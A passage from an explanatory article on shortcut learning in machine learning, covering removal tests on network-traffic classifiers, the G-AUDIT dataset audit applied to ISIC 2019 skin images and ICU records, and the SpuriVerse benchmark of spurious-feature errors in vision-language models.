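| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 37.9% |

Zeroing the addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, and did the same for a simple decision tree. Wang and colleagues also describe server names as a consistent shortcut, but NetMamba's accuracy rose on three of the six datasets when these were removed. Some of these small changes are probably noise, since each SurfsharkVPN test set had only about 150 recordings.

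The statistical ranking and the removal test gave different results for sequence numbers. In VPN traffic, replacing absolute sequence numbers with relative ones barely changed the AMI, so Wang and colleagues concluded that these fields were not strong shortcuts there. Yet after the same replacement, NetMamba lost about 9 points on SurfsharkVPN, while the decision tree lost less than 1 point. A statistic calculated from the data cannot show which fields a particular model uses.

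If removing a field lowers accuracy, the field was helping the model, but removing a legitimate field would also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that the server name can be a sound way to identify an app but a fragile way to detect malware, because malware makers try to evade detection. A small drop in accuracy is also inconclusive if the model trains on the altered data, because it can learn to get the same information from another field.

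### Auditing the data before training

G-AUDIT, an audit method by Drenkow and colleagues, looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains the final model. It scores each recorded attribute on utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, corrected for chance. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input.

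Suppose a cancer clinic supplied 80 of 100 malignant skin images and 20 of 100 benign ones. Knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is about 0.28 bits before any correction. The clinic is a possible shortcut only if the images also reveal it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) explains that they could, because a cancer clinic may use a better camera than a general clinic and often place a ruler beside the lesion. A patient's own smartphone picture would have neither clue.

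In the example, a network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer, which would make the clinic seem more detectable than it is. When the disease influences the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images. When the inputs influence the label instead, it trains one network on all the data, because splitting the data by label can create a correlation between the inputs. For example, if two separate conditions can both cause death, they would become correlated among patients who died, since a patient without one is more likely to have had the other.

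Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
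| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width had the highest combined scores. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original height and width from other clues. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly detectable, but it was almost useless for predicting the label in this dataset. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours for other reasons, such as having few training examples of them.

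A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own, so Drenkow and colleagues estimate the possible damage with a planted correlation:

1. Add an obvious mark to the images that matches the label.
2. Flip the mark in some images until its utility equals that of the real attribute.
3. Train a classifier on the marked images.
4. Compare its AUC on similar test images with its AUC when the mark always contradicts the label.

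For the utility of the three highest-scoring attributes, this worst case was an AUC drop of about 0.2. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, reports that the approach reliably identified nearly invisible marks in tests with hundreds of trained models.

A flagged attribute is only a risk, because the scores describe the dataset and a classifier may learn another feature first or ignore the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues also examined a network trained to detect malignancy. A new final layer could predict the year of collection from the network's internal features almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, but this does not establish that the year influenced the network's diagnoses. A genuine cause can also score high, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each flagged attribute. An audit also cannot flag attributes that are missing from the records, such as the presence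 of a ruler.

### Collecting a model's mistakes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from web-scale data that nobody can annotate for every shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a model's errors. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. It then flagged 1,717 of those errors as possibly due to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In some of these, a model answers that the weather is rainy when an image shows a person with an umbrella, although the sun is visible.

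For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. This left 124 questions, each with its original image and the ten generated images that contained the feature.

A harmless feature can pass the 30-point threshold by chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 50% with or without the feature, chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, the feature would pass about 35% of the time. Human review makes false cases less likely, but some of the 124 may not be real shortcuts. A few categories are shortcuts only in a loose sense, since a model that mistakes a mannequin for a real person may simply be unable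 to tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. The models scored between 15% and 38% on the original images, where random guessing would give 41%, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Comparing these scores exaggerates the effect of the spurious features, because the researchers chose the original images from GPT-4o's mistakes but drew the ordinary questions at random. The generated pairs are better evidence because the images in each pair were designed to differ mainly in the suspected feature.

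GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42% when the prompt told it to describe spurious features first and then answer without relying on them. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on questions about features absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 35% to 46% after training on original images, and to 78% after training on the generated ones.

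Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But the obvious answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data, so the model could also have learned to avoid obvious answers. A Colored MNIST test with reversed colours has the same weakness. The fine-tuned model also lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, as one would expect if it sometimes rejected obvious answers that were correct. A mixed test, in which the umbrella sometimes does mean rain, would help distinguish the two explanations.

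### What real data add to planted tests

The X-ray network failed much as a pooled model does on Colored MNIST. In both cases, a clue that varied between sources improved accuracy on the pooled data but stopped helping elsewhere. Performance fell less for the X-rays, partly because the correlation disappeared instead of reversing. All the Indiana images came from one hospital system, so knowing the hospital could not help to rank them. The closest equivalent in Colored MNIST would be a test set with shuffled colours.

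Real shortcuts often overlap, which makes removal tests harder to interpret. Suppose a skin classifier calls a lesion malignant if it detects either a ruler or the cancer clinic's camera. Erasing the ruler from the clinic's pictures would not change the prediction, because the camera alone is enough to trigger it. A researcher who tested each clue separately would wrongly conclude that the classifier used neither. ISIC 2019 may have this problem, since year, height and width could all reflect the same clinic. The cancer slides may have it too, since grade, MSI and other mutations tend to occur together. Most datasets with planted spurious features have only one, so a method can succeed on them without being able to handle overlapping shortcuts.

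In real data, whether a feature is legitimate can also depend on what the prediction is used for. Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death and found that treatment with dopamine, a drug that supports blood pressure, was highly detectable. Doctors give dopamine to very ill patients, so knowing who received it can help a hospital forecast deaths under its current practice. The same association would mislead a doctor deciding whether to give the drug, as in the invented hospital.
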